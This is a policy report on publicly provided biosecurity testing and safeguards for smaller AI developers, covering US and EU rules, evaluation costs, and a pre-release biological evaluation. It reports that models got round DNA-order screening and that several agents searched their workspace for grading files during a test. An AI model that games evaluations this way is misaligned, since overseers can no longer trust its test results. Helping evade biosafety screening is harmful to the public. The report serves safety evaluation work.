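# Public provision of biosecurity testing and safeguards for smaller AI developers

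## What smaller AI developers are asked to do about biological misuse, and why that may favour large firms

Public provision of biosecurity testing and safeguards means that a government, a nonprofit or an industry body gives AI developers, free or below cost, the tests, tools and information they need to keep their models from helping with biological misuse. Biological misuse means using an AI model to help plan, make, obtain or release a harmful pathogen or toxin. The largest AI companies employ their own specialists for this work. A company of twelve people or a university laboratory usually cannot, and much of the work costs about the same regardless of the developer's size. Some critics of AI regulation conclude that safety expectations protect the firms that can already afford to meet them.

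### How a model could help, and how developers check

A general-purpose chatbot could increase the number of people able to do harm. It can explain a method in plain words, pull together findings from many papers, or suggest why an experiment failed, help a novice would otherwise need from an experienced colleague. A biological AI model, trained mainly on data such as protein or DNA sequences, doesn't teach laboratory technique, but it can propose new sequences. It might therefore let someone who already has the skills attempt something worse than they could have designed alone.

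In both cases, the aim is to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model compared with the internet and other existing tools. A model that recites a textbook gives very little uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the first of three US state laws on the most advanced models, uses much the same baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere.

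Developers look for uplift with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its protections hold. A simple evaluation asks the model a few hundred questions about laboratory troubleshooting and compares its score with that of trained virologists. In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful help from the model. For example, a microbiologist might spend a week rewording refused requests to see whether any version gets through. A safeguard is anything that makes the model less useful for misuse. One example is a safety classifier, a separate model that reads each request and blocks those it labels harmful. It will sometimes block a legitimate request, such as one from a vaccine researcher, which is called a false positive.

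### Four kinds of smaller developer

"Smaller developer" here means any company, university team or nonprofit that trains or adapts models without the staff and revenue of the largest laboratories. These developers are in four quite different situations.

A start-up that serves its own model sees every request. It can put a classifier in front of the model, suspend an account, or fix a weakness on the day somebody reports it. But it has few staff, and possibly none of them knows which biology questions are dangerous. A classifier that blocks legitimate questions will drive away the biologists among its customers.

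An open-weight laboratory publishes its model's trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter them, and the laboratory cannot take them back. A classifier on the laboratory's website has no effect on copies run elsewhere, and people with a copy can often remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data at a small fraction of the original cost. Most of the protective work therefore has to happen before release: filtering hazardous material out of the training data, trying safeguards meant to survive tampering, and testing the model after altering it as an attacker would.

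An academic team with a biological AI model may consist of a professor and some doctoral students funded by a grant. Many such models produce sequences or structures instead of sentences, so a question-and-answer test reveals almost nothing about them, and the team needs tests built for its type of model. It may also need managed access (release only to vetted users, with conditions), which someone has to keep administering after the students graduate.

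A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model, say on its own drug-discovery data, inherits safeguards that it did not design and may not be able to inspect. The extra training can accidentally weaken them. The firm mostly needs a quick, cheap retest after each change, and needs the original developer to tell it what earlier tests found.

### What is law, what is voluntary and what customers want

In the United States, almost no smaller developer has a specific legal duty to test for biological risk. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws based on a common template, which *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls a de facto national standard. All three laws cover "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue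 above $500 million in the previous year. A developer above both thresholds must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, and how it responds to them. It must also publish summaries of the results of these assessments.

California's law is in force. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both take effect on 1 January 2027, though the Illinois act's framework duties do not start until 2028. Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires a yearly independent audit of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

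A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold has far fewer duties. It must publish a basic report with each new model (release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions), report critical safety incidents, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. None of these duties requires a biological evaluation, and New York's civil penalties apply only to large developers. Few firms are near the computing threshold. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Those counts are based partly on outside estimates because many developers do not disclose how much computing they use.

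The European Union's AI Act covers smaller models than the American rules do. Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²³ operations must supply technical documentation and have a copyright policy. At 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and secure it. A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail on these duties. CSIS notes that the European AI Office can also designate smaller models as subject to the additional requirements. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to enforce the rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

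A start-up with its own model is normally outside the state laws. In Europe it only has to complete paperwork, unless its model is in the upper tier because it is very large or the AI Office designates it. The same holds for an open-weight laboratory. Publishing the weights does not exempt it from the state laws, and the European Act relaxes some documentation duties for open-source models only while they stay below the upper tier. A well-funded laboratory of either kind could have to complete a full risk assessment under the European Act even if it has no duties under California's law.

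The academic team falls outside nearly all of these rules. A narrow biological model, whatever its size, does not appear to meet the states' requirement that a model be "designed for generality of output". The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York also exempts universities' academic research, while California does not. In Europe, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it passes the computing threshold and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only designs proteins does not seem to meet that definition either. This is odd, because biological models are one of the two sources of concern about biological misuse.

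Most firms that fine-tune models also fall outside these rules. California and New York count the computing power that a developer has itself used, so adapting another company's frontier model does not make a firm a frontier developer. An earlier version of New York's bill also covered "distilled" models, small ones trained to imitate a larger one, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators left them out of the final text. In the EU, a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says the firm's documentation need cover only the modification, unless the original model is in the upper tier.

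Congress has passed nothing comparable. Two Republican representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with Democratic support. The original version would set duties, including independent audits, in tiers based on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By early December the bill was one of three major proposals (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Another, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

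Voluntary arrangements also centre on big companies. By June 2026 the US Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had agreements to test models before release with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CSIS lists no such agreement with a small developer. An executive order of June 2026 set up another voluntary framework for early government access. Twenty leading companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024, promising to write and publish safety frameworks.

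Customers' demands are the hardest to describe because they are set out in private contracts. A drug company that wants to license a model can ask for test results, and a cloud platform or an upstream developer can ban weapons work in its terms. Such buyers might naturally use the large laboratories' published frameworks as their standard. If they do, a small firm that no statute covers may still have to show that it has taken similar measures.

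### The entry-barrier argument

An entry barrier, or moat, is a cost or requirement that newcomers must bear and that shields established firms (incumbents) from competition. Applied to biological safety, the argument has four steps:

1. Testing for biological misuse and building safeguards is largely a fixed cost, one that depends little on how many customers the developer has.
2. A fixed cost takes a bigger share of a small firm's budget than of a large firm's.
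3. For some would-be competitors that share is big enough that they never enter the market, or never release the model.
4. Incumbents therefore face fewer rivals, and gain from the expectation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that adequate testing and safeguards cost $2 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a firm that earns $20 million and 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion. This very uneven burden does not by itself show that the cost would keep smaller firms out of the market.

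The charge of regulatory capture adds a claim about motive to those four steps. It holds that large companies ask for rules because the rules suit them, and that they steer the public body that writes or applies them. Its best-known exponent is David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI. In September 2026, when the heads of leading laboratories were calling for slower development, Sacks replied that they needed no permission from Washington to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported his reply with approval. Sacks wanted product liability to discipline AI companies instead of an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a fuller plan for binding rules on all frontier companies. *Dario Amodei Again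 Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) said the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called it "regulatory capture".

Some supporters of regulation share this suspicion. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), published in the left-leaning New Republic, called Trump a fool for holding that AI needs no regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

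Supporters of the rules respond mainly that the thresholds exempt smaller developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Ripon Advance that the bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and leaves start-ups alone. During the drafting of California's law, a State Assembly committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the final law raised it to $500 million. New York also charges large developers for the running costs of its oversight office.

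Supporters also say that the laws require little that is new. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally friendly to business, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point". A critic could reply that one would expect incumbents to favour rules that require what they already do.

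The thresholds also mean that a small firm exempt from testing may release a model that nobody has tested, and small size does not guarantee low risk. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, or more so. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be necessary. Smaller firms can therefore lose their exemption just as their models become capable enough to pose serious risks.

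Public provision is meant to keep the protection without exempting smaller developers. A shared body would build the evaluations once and run them for developers that cannot do so themselves. It would also publish guidance, release classifiers and filtered training data, and pass on warnings about threats. Each developer would still have to adapt these resources to its own product, monitor any users it has, and decide whether to release the product.

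The case for sharing biological safety work does not depend entirely on Sacks being right. If the work keeps competitors out, sharing it should let more of them in. If it keeps nobody out and small developers skip it, sharing it could still get more models tested. A programme could achieve one of these aims and not the other, so its designers need to decide early which one they are funding.

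## Counting what testing and safeguards cost, and which costs can be shared

Some biological safety costs are fixed and others aren't, but the entry-barrier argument assumes that they are mostly fixed. Developers publish very little about what they spend, and outside estimates don't make up for that. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls compliance cost estimates for AI laws "notoriously unreliable". But the few real figures that exist show roughly which jobs cost hundreds of dollars and which cost millions.

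### Automated benchmarks

An automated benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with an answer key that a script can run on any model. Writing one is expensive because specialists have to draft and check every question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives costs for two benchmarks in its post *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). The Virology Capabilities Test, on troubleshooting virology experiments, cost an estimated $0.4 million to build. LAB-Bench, a broader set on biology research, cost $2.9 million.

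Running a finished benchmark is far cheaper than building one. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how a newcomer can do it. Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. It is not a small developer (one stage of Beam's training used more than 10,000 chips), but it used existing biology questions instead of writing its own. It ran four text-only question sets from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit: 200 questions on molecular biology, 96 on advanced biological problems, 107 on virology and 100 on laboratory work with human pathogens.

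That makes 503 questions. Reflection put each to the model three times, for a total of 1,509 answers, and capped each answer at 65,536 tokens, the word fragments that models process. If every answer had reached the cap, the output would have totaled about 99 million tokens. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, lists commercial prices of $0.29 to $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, the maximum output would cost about $30 to $1,500 per model. Grading the free-form answers adds a little, but most answers will be much shorter than the cap.

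Tests in which a model uses tools to work through a task over many steps tend to cost more. None of the published prices are for biology, but they give the scale. *Risky-Bench* needed about 1,000 runs per model, at $50 to $500. *EarlyEval* (2026) found that one pass through a software-engineering benchmark costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, and a developer that retests after every change pays this each time. Costs rise even faster for a university group, as *The Price of Progress* (2025) points out, because a study may need many models and several benchmarks. In the most expensive example, a single run of Stanford's HELM, a broad benchmark suite, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees plus 20,000 hours of processor time, according to *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

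These bills leave out the cost of staff to notice when a test goes wrong. Reflection used Inspect, a testing platform from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Inspect's instructions specify a format for answers, and some models copied a stray dollar sign from them, so the scoring treated clear answers as missing. Reflection caught the problem and corrected for it. A team that didn't would have underestimated what its model knew, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

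So almost any firm that can afford to train a model can afford to run the benchmarks. But as METR explains, these tests can help companies rule out danger only while models do worse than experts. On the human-pathogen questions, all 13 models that Reflection tested beat the expert reference score of 31%. The lowest scored 48.3%, and the highest, Beam, scored 61%.

Reflection still rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", because its standard was whether Beam added materially to the threat from comparable open-weight models. That is a reasonable question before a release, but a developer can answer it without learning whether any of those models would help a real person make a weapon. To find that out, the developer has to pay for tests that involve people.

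### Expert red-teaming

There is no reliable public price for a biological red-teaming exercise. Developers name their testers and sometimes describe the findings, but contracts stay private.

To illustrate with invented numbers, four biologists working for two weeks at $150 an hour would cost $48,000. The developer would also need people to try to get round the safeguards, prepare secure access and write up the results. A modest exercise could easily reach $100,000, and it would test only one version of one model. If the experts found a serious weakness, the developer would have to fix it and then pay at least some of them to test again.

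A developer can buy some red-teaming output ready-made. Reflection trained Beam partly on jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) from outside vendors, along with examples from its own testers. A vendor can sell the same collection many times, but it can sell two weeks of a biologist's time only once.

### Trials with human participants

Red-teaming shows what an expert can extract from a model, but to measure uplift directly, researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet.

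A study is cheaper to run when participants work only at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study from Scale AI and SecureBio, novices worked on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity and had up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Novices with AI models did substantially better than those without.

Good cost figures for this kind of study are lacking. Participants' pay may not be the largest cost. At a hypothetical $30 an hour, 100 people working 13 hours each would earn $39,000. Researchers must also write the tasks, recruit and supervise the participants, obtain ethics approval and grade the answers. Covering several models in a single study, as this one did, lowers the cost per model.

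### Laboratory studies

Someone who does well on a written test may still be unable to grow anything in a laboratory, so the most expensive tests put people in a real one. Until recently, the public studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer, or ran only briefly. In February, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest so far, a randomised trial.

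Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

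The participants got a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions on how to reach them. They had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials and a virus that doesn't cause disease. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

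The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not significant. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that this surprised many experts, who had expected more uplift. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

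There were some signs that AI helped. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

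The range is wide because so few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard sample-size calculation suggests that a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as this trial had. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it provides little evidence about a moderate one, and current models are much stronger.

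METR puts the total cost of the trial at $1.9 million, and the labour at four people's dedicated work for over a year. (The post's writer helped run the trial.) That comes to about $12,400 per participant or, with an average of 37 sessions each, about $84 per participant-hour in the laboratory. The trial cost less than writing LAB-Bench did, but anyone with access to LAB-Bench can run it again for very little, while a new trial needs new participants and another eight weeks.

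METR argues that most of the costs are fixed, because adding another model is easy once participants are in place. That holds for a trial like this one, in which people could switch freely between three companies' products, because it measures what AI models as a group do for novices. A small developer that wanted results for its own model would need a separate group of participants who used only that model, so the cost would rise with each model added.

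Most small developers have little reason to want a laboratory trial of their own. If a start-up's model is weaker at biology than the models in a recent trial, that trial's result already gives it a rough upper limit. This inference is imperfect because benchmark scores don't predict laboratory results, which is why trials are run. It is least reliable for a model with special biological training or tools, which could be weaker in general and still more useful for the task being tested.

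Trials like this one are also slow. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR therefore proposes a laboratory trial about every six months to check the benchmarks that developers run on each new model. But the proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds more risk than expected, which an open-weight developer can't do after release.

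### Classifiers, user checks and investigators

Testing is intermittent, but a developer that serves its own model also has to run safeguards every day. Two published figures describe what these safeguards cost, and both need careful interpretation.

One figure comes from Amodei, who writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that for "some models", classifiers against bioweapons are "close to 5% of total inference costs". Inference means running a trained model to answer users. The figure is not an average for Anthropic, and it doesn't include the cost of building the classifiers or of the staff who deal with what they flag.

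OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that in "some of our recent launches", safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* repeated the figure without the word "some". The 16% is a peak. OpenAI often starts with stricter policies and heavier checking at launch, then adjusts. The figure also covers every kind of harm, including self-harm and unsafe images and video, so biology accounts for only part of it. OpenAI doesn't explain what it counts as total compute.

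OpenAI and Anthropic measured different things and divided by different totals, so their figures do not show that OpenAI spends three times as much on biological safety. They do show that the daily cost of safeguards can be a noticeable percentage of the cost of running a model. Amodei worries that competition will tempt companies to save this money by removing their classifiers.

A small firm may be able to spend much less. OpenAI gives away gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that read a written policy and judge whether a message breaks it. OpenRouter's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a listing on a marketplace for hosted models, prices the smaller one at $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. If each check reads 3,000 tokens and writes 300, a million checks would cost about $315. OpenAI cuts its own costs further by using a small, fast classifier to pick out messages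 about biology, so the slower model reads only those. This estimate doesn't measure how accurately a general-purpose tool like this catches dangerous biology questions.

The large fixed cost is building a good specialised classifier. OpenAI says this usually means labelling thousands of examples by hand, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. METR thinks recent classifiers for chemical, biological and nuclear risks probably took teams of engineers months to build. Neither gives a price. At a hypothetical $250,000 a year each, six engineers working for six months would cost $750,000, not including pay for biologists to label examples.

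No useful public figures exist for the cost of user checks, such as confirming that a customer works at a research institute. The cost grows with the number of applicants. If a trained employee needs half an hour per applicant, 1,000 applicants take 500 hours, or about a quarter of a full-time employee's year. A firm can reduce the cost by checking only the users who want access to sensitive biology.

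Investigators review the accounts that classifiers flag and decide whether to ban the user or call the police. There are no good public figures for what this costs, but small firms struggle because round-the-clock cover requires a minimum team. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes just over four people on 40-hour weeks, and realistically five once they take holidays. The firm needs those five whether they see three serious cases a year or three hundred. Above that minimum, the team grows with the number of users.

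### Two invented firms

Some of these costs take a larger share of a small firm's budget than of a large one's. Suppose one firm has a yearly budget of $20 million and another has $5 billion. Each spends $2 million a year on testing, roughly the price of one laboratory trial, which is 10% of the small firm's budget and 0.04% of the large firm's. Each spends 40% of its budget on inference and 5% of that on classifiers, so classifiers take 2% of both budgets. The small firm employs five investigators and the large one fifty, at $200,000 each, which comes to 5% of the small firm's budget and 0.2% of the large firm's. All of these numbers are illustrative.

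| Yearly cost | Firm with $20 million | Firm with $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Testing programme | $2 million (10%) | $2 million (0.04%) |
| Investigators | $1 million (5%) | $10 million (0.2%) |
| Running classifiers | $0.4 million (2%) | $100 million (2%) |
| Total | $3.4 million (17%) | $112 million (2.2%) |

The large firm pays 33 times as much as the small firm in dollars, but less than a seventh as much as a share of its budget. Nearly all of the difference in budget share comes from testing and the minimum size of the investigation team. Classifiers take the same share of both budgets because their running cost rises and falls with use.

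The example probably exaggerates the gap in testing. A firm with a more capable model has more to test and would likely spend well over $2 million, while a real firm with $20 million would be unwise to buy a laboratory trial by itself. Even so, if a public provider took over nine-tenths of the testing in the example, the small firm's total spending on testing and safeguards would drop from 17% of its budget to 8%. The firm would still have to pay $1.4 million for investigators and classifiers.

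### What one payment can cover

Whether a provider can take over a cost depends on what happens when a second developer needs the same test or safeguard. Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the supplier can exclude people from using them.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper from Oxford University's AI governance initiative and partner organisations, set out the four possible combinations:

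- A public good leaves as much for others, and nobody can be shut out. A stable climate is an example.
- A club good also leaves as much for others, but the supplier can exclude people, as an academic journal excludes those who don't subscribe.
- A common good is open to all but runs down with use, like fish in the ocean.
- A private good runs down with use and its owner can exclude others, as with an oil reserve.

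As with other public goods, a company that invests in safety bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Each company can also free-ride by waiting for somebody else to pay. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that markets may therefore supply too little AI safety.

Blomquist and colleagues also describe an exception, which the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group", in which someone has enough resources, and enough to gain, to supply the good whatever others do. They have powerful states in mind, but large AI companies sometimes play this role. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues, and OpenAI lets anyone use gpt-oss-safeguard for free. Maginative reports that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set up ROOST, a $27 million nonprofit, to build online safety tools so that smaller platforms needn't start from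 scratch. Shared provision can therefore begin without a government. But whoever pays will tend to build what suits them, and none of these companies has a strong reason to build tests for a university's protein model.

Blomquist and colleagues discuss AI safety as a whole and don't propose specific measures. Applied to the separate items that a small developer needs, their categories come out like this:

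| Item | Leaves as much for others? | Can the provider shut people out? | Kind of good | Costs that stay with each developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets | Yes, until they leak | Yes | Club | Running the tests, reading the scores |
| Published results | Yes | No | Public | Testing its own changes |
| Guidance | Yes | No, once public | Public | Staff time to follow it |
| Downloadable classifiers | Yes | No, once public | Public | Computing, handling of false positives |
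| Filtered training data | Yes | Only with managed access | Public or club | Training the model |
| Threat reports | Yes | Yes | Club | Acting on the warnings |
| Expert time | No | Yes | Private | Fixing what the experts find |

Guidance is easy to share because writing it costs the same for ten readers as for ten thousand, and the provider can leave out anything hazardous.

Test sets are also cheap to share, but a provider shouldn't publish them. If the questions end up in training data, a model can memorise the answers, which makes its score meaningless. The questions could also show a malicious reader which knowledge matters. This reflects a tension Blomquist and colleagues identify between sharing advances in safety and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. The provider therefore has to restrict access, which makes the test set a club good even if membership is free.

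A provider should budget for a steady supply of new questions, because paying for them once will not cover testing for long. The question sets that Reflection used date from August 2025 to July 2026, and METR notes that models surpass experts on most benchmarks within months.

Sharing test results is underrated. To judge Beam, Reflection also ran the tests on 12 other companies' models. The next open-weight laboratory to make the same comparison will have to repeat much of that work unless it can reuse the scores, which requires everyone to use the same questions and settings. Published results for a base model also give firms that fine-tune it a starting point, though they still have to retest their own versions.

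A classifier that developers can download is a public good. Sharing it saves them the cost of building one, but they still have to pay to run it. If the provider also runs the classifier for everyone, each request takes up computing time that nobody else can use, and the provider's bill grows as developers' products get more requests.

A provider can usually publish filtered training data, but the material that the filter removed, and perhaps the details of how the filter works, need tighter control. Threat reports lose much of their value if the people they describe can read them, so a provider will want to know who receives them.

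A bigger budget expands the supply of expert time only slowly. METR considers talent, above all people who can run operations well, a greater obstacle to laboratory trials than cost. A virologist who spends an afternoon on one company's model can't spend it on another's. If a provider offers that time free to everyone, it turns a private good into a common resource, like an ocean fishery, and a long queue will form.

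A provider has good reason to put its scarce experts first on work that many developers can use. A virologist's question in a shared test set helps every developer that runs the set, until the question leaks or goes out of date, while a day of red-teaming for one start-up mostly helps that start-up. The provider can't put all its experts on shared work, though, because no shared test set will find the particular weaknesses in a start-up's own safeguards.

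## Running a biological testing service that smaller developers can use

OpenAI let SecureBio test GPT-6.2 Astra, its latest flagship model, for biological misuse before releasing it on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives enough dates and findings to follow the work from start to finish. OpenAI is a very large developer, but a start-up would go through much the same stages, and the dates show which stages take money and staff.

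### From application to retest

SecureBio already knew its client when it assessed GPT-6.2. It had tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 for a week in April and had since assessed GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so nobody had to ask whether the new model was worth testing. A service open to everyone would have to decide that for each applicant. The GPT-6.2 assessment took 18 days from first access to final report. At that pace, a team testing one model at a time without a break could finish about 20 models a year.

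An application form should collect the facts needed to choose a test: whether the developer will publish the weights, what biological data and tools the model has, how it scores on an inexpensive benchmark, and when it is due to be released. Many applicants will only need a test they can run themselves.

The developer and the testing service then have to agree on terms, and SecureBio publishes its standard ones. SecureBio chooses the methods and writes its own public report, which the developer sees in advance. The developer can ask it to remove confidential business information, but cannot have a result removed for being unflattering. The developer may not train on the tests, and it gets overall scores rather than scores for each question, which also protects the questions. SecureBio charges some companies for its costs and discloses whether it took money. Fixed terms like these would help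 a firm with no lawyer, because it could sign them without negotiating.

The most important part of the contract is which versions of the model the developer hands over. SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the one the public will use, and one without safety filters or safety training. OpenAI supplied GPT-6.2 Astra in three main versions, all with the same underlying model. One had the full safeguards of the public product. Another had its biological classifiers switched off but kept its trained refusals. The third, an unreleased "railfree" version, had neither the classifiers nor the trained refusals. Testers can use the railfree version to find out what the model can do, and the version without classifiers to find out what protection is left when someone gets past them.

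SecureBio got access on 26 October and ran four kinds of test. On its virology troubleshooting questions, the model with classifiers off scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. It did slightly better than earlier models on human pathogens and worse on molecular biology and highly specialised problems. Two longer tasks tested the model as an agent. In one, it had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers about them, and the railfree version sometimes beat the published results. The other tested whether the model could get round DNA suppliers' order screening. SecureBio also ran BioTIER, its refusal benchmark, and had virologists question the model by hand.

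SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, after only four days. The important finding was that the model, with classifiers off, refused just 2.1% of requests in the screening task, although earlier pre-release models had refused all of them in the same condition. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, giving advice that could still apply to a dangerous sequence. OpenAI sent updated launch candidates on 6 November, and its revised version refused every request with classifiers off. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

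Every version with full safeguards had refused the task throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the gap. The gap mattered because users can sometimes get past classifiers with a jailbreak, and a developer may switch the classifiers off for trusted customers.

SecureBio did only part of the biological testing of GPT-6.2. According to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), OpenAI's own account of the model's biological capabilities runs to 16 pages. For one exploratory test, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the results would support. Another firm, Sequitur Research, tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone.

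### What a ten-person laboratory could manage

Developers can supply the right versions fairly easily. A start-up that puts a classifier in front of its model can switch the classifier off for the tester in an afternoon. If it saved a copy of the model from before safety training, it already has something close to a railfree version. If not, the testing service can make one by fine-tuning the model. The service should fine-tune an open-weight model even if a saved copy exists, because outsiders will do the same.

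Time is a bigger problem. If one engineer spends 18 days answering the testers' questions, the laboratory loses a tenth of its staff for that period. Testing also delays the release, which a start-up may have promised to customers or investors.

The repair is the hardest stage. OpenAI had a week between the preliminary findings and the updated launch candidates, and it has staff who work only on safety training. A ten-person laboratory might have one person doing that work part-time. A repair can also break something else. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how one stage of Reflection's safety training improved the refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% but reduced the answering of harmless ones by 10.5%. A later stage partly reversed both changes. A retest therefore has to cover harmless requests too, and the service should plan to give each client at least one retest and some advice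 on how to make the repair.

Reflection's testing also shows how much a newcomer can do without an outside biological tester running everything. Besides the question sets, it ran two of SecureBio's agent tasks on Beam and 12 other open models. A script alone wasn't enough to score the tasks, so staff read through what the models had done. They found that several, including Beam, had searched their workspace for files about how the test would grade them. Staff had to check these searches, which turned up nothing useful.

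One task, on DNA screening, resembled the one that exposed the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra. Beam refused none of the requests. It ranked only eleventh of 13 on the task, and Reflection kept Beam's "Limited" rating. OpenAI had treated a similar lack of refusals as a problem to fix before launch. Reflection's decision is defensible under its own standard, but the company was judging its own product.

Reflection also paid for a small trial in which 20 novices each had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. An expert scored the plans. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift.

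That conclusion goes too far. The trial had no group working with the internet alone, so it compared two models with each other and could not measure uplift from either. Twenty people would have been too few even with such a group. In an hour's consultation, someone who designs such trials might have noticed the missing group before Reflection paid for the rest of the trial. A small laboratory can run question sets and refusal tests by itself, and a public service would help it most with designing studies, interpreting results and fixing the problems found.

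### Who gets tested now

In the United States, the obvious provider is CAISSI (formerly CAISI, the name used in earlier sections). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, as OpenAI did for SecureBio. All five developers with testing agreements are very large.

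CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download, and it has published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* mentions that evaluation without saying whether it covered biology, and NIST does not break down the 40 evaluations by subject. The centre gave SecureBio a contract for biological evaluations, which is indirect evidence of biological work but does not establish which models were tested. Neither NIST nor Axios names a smaller developer that the centre has served.

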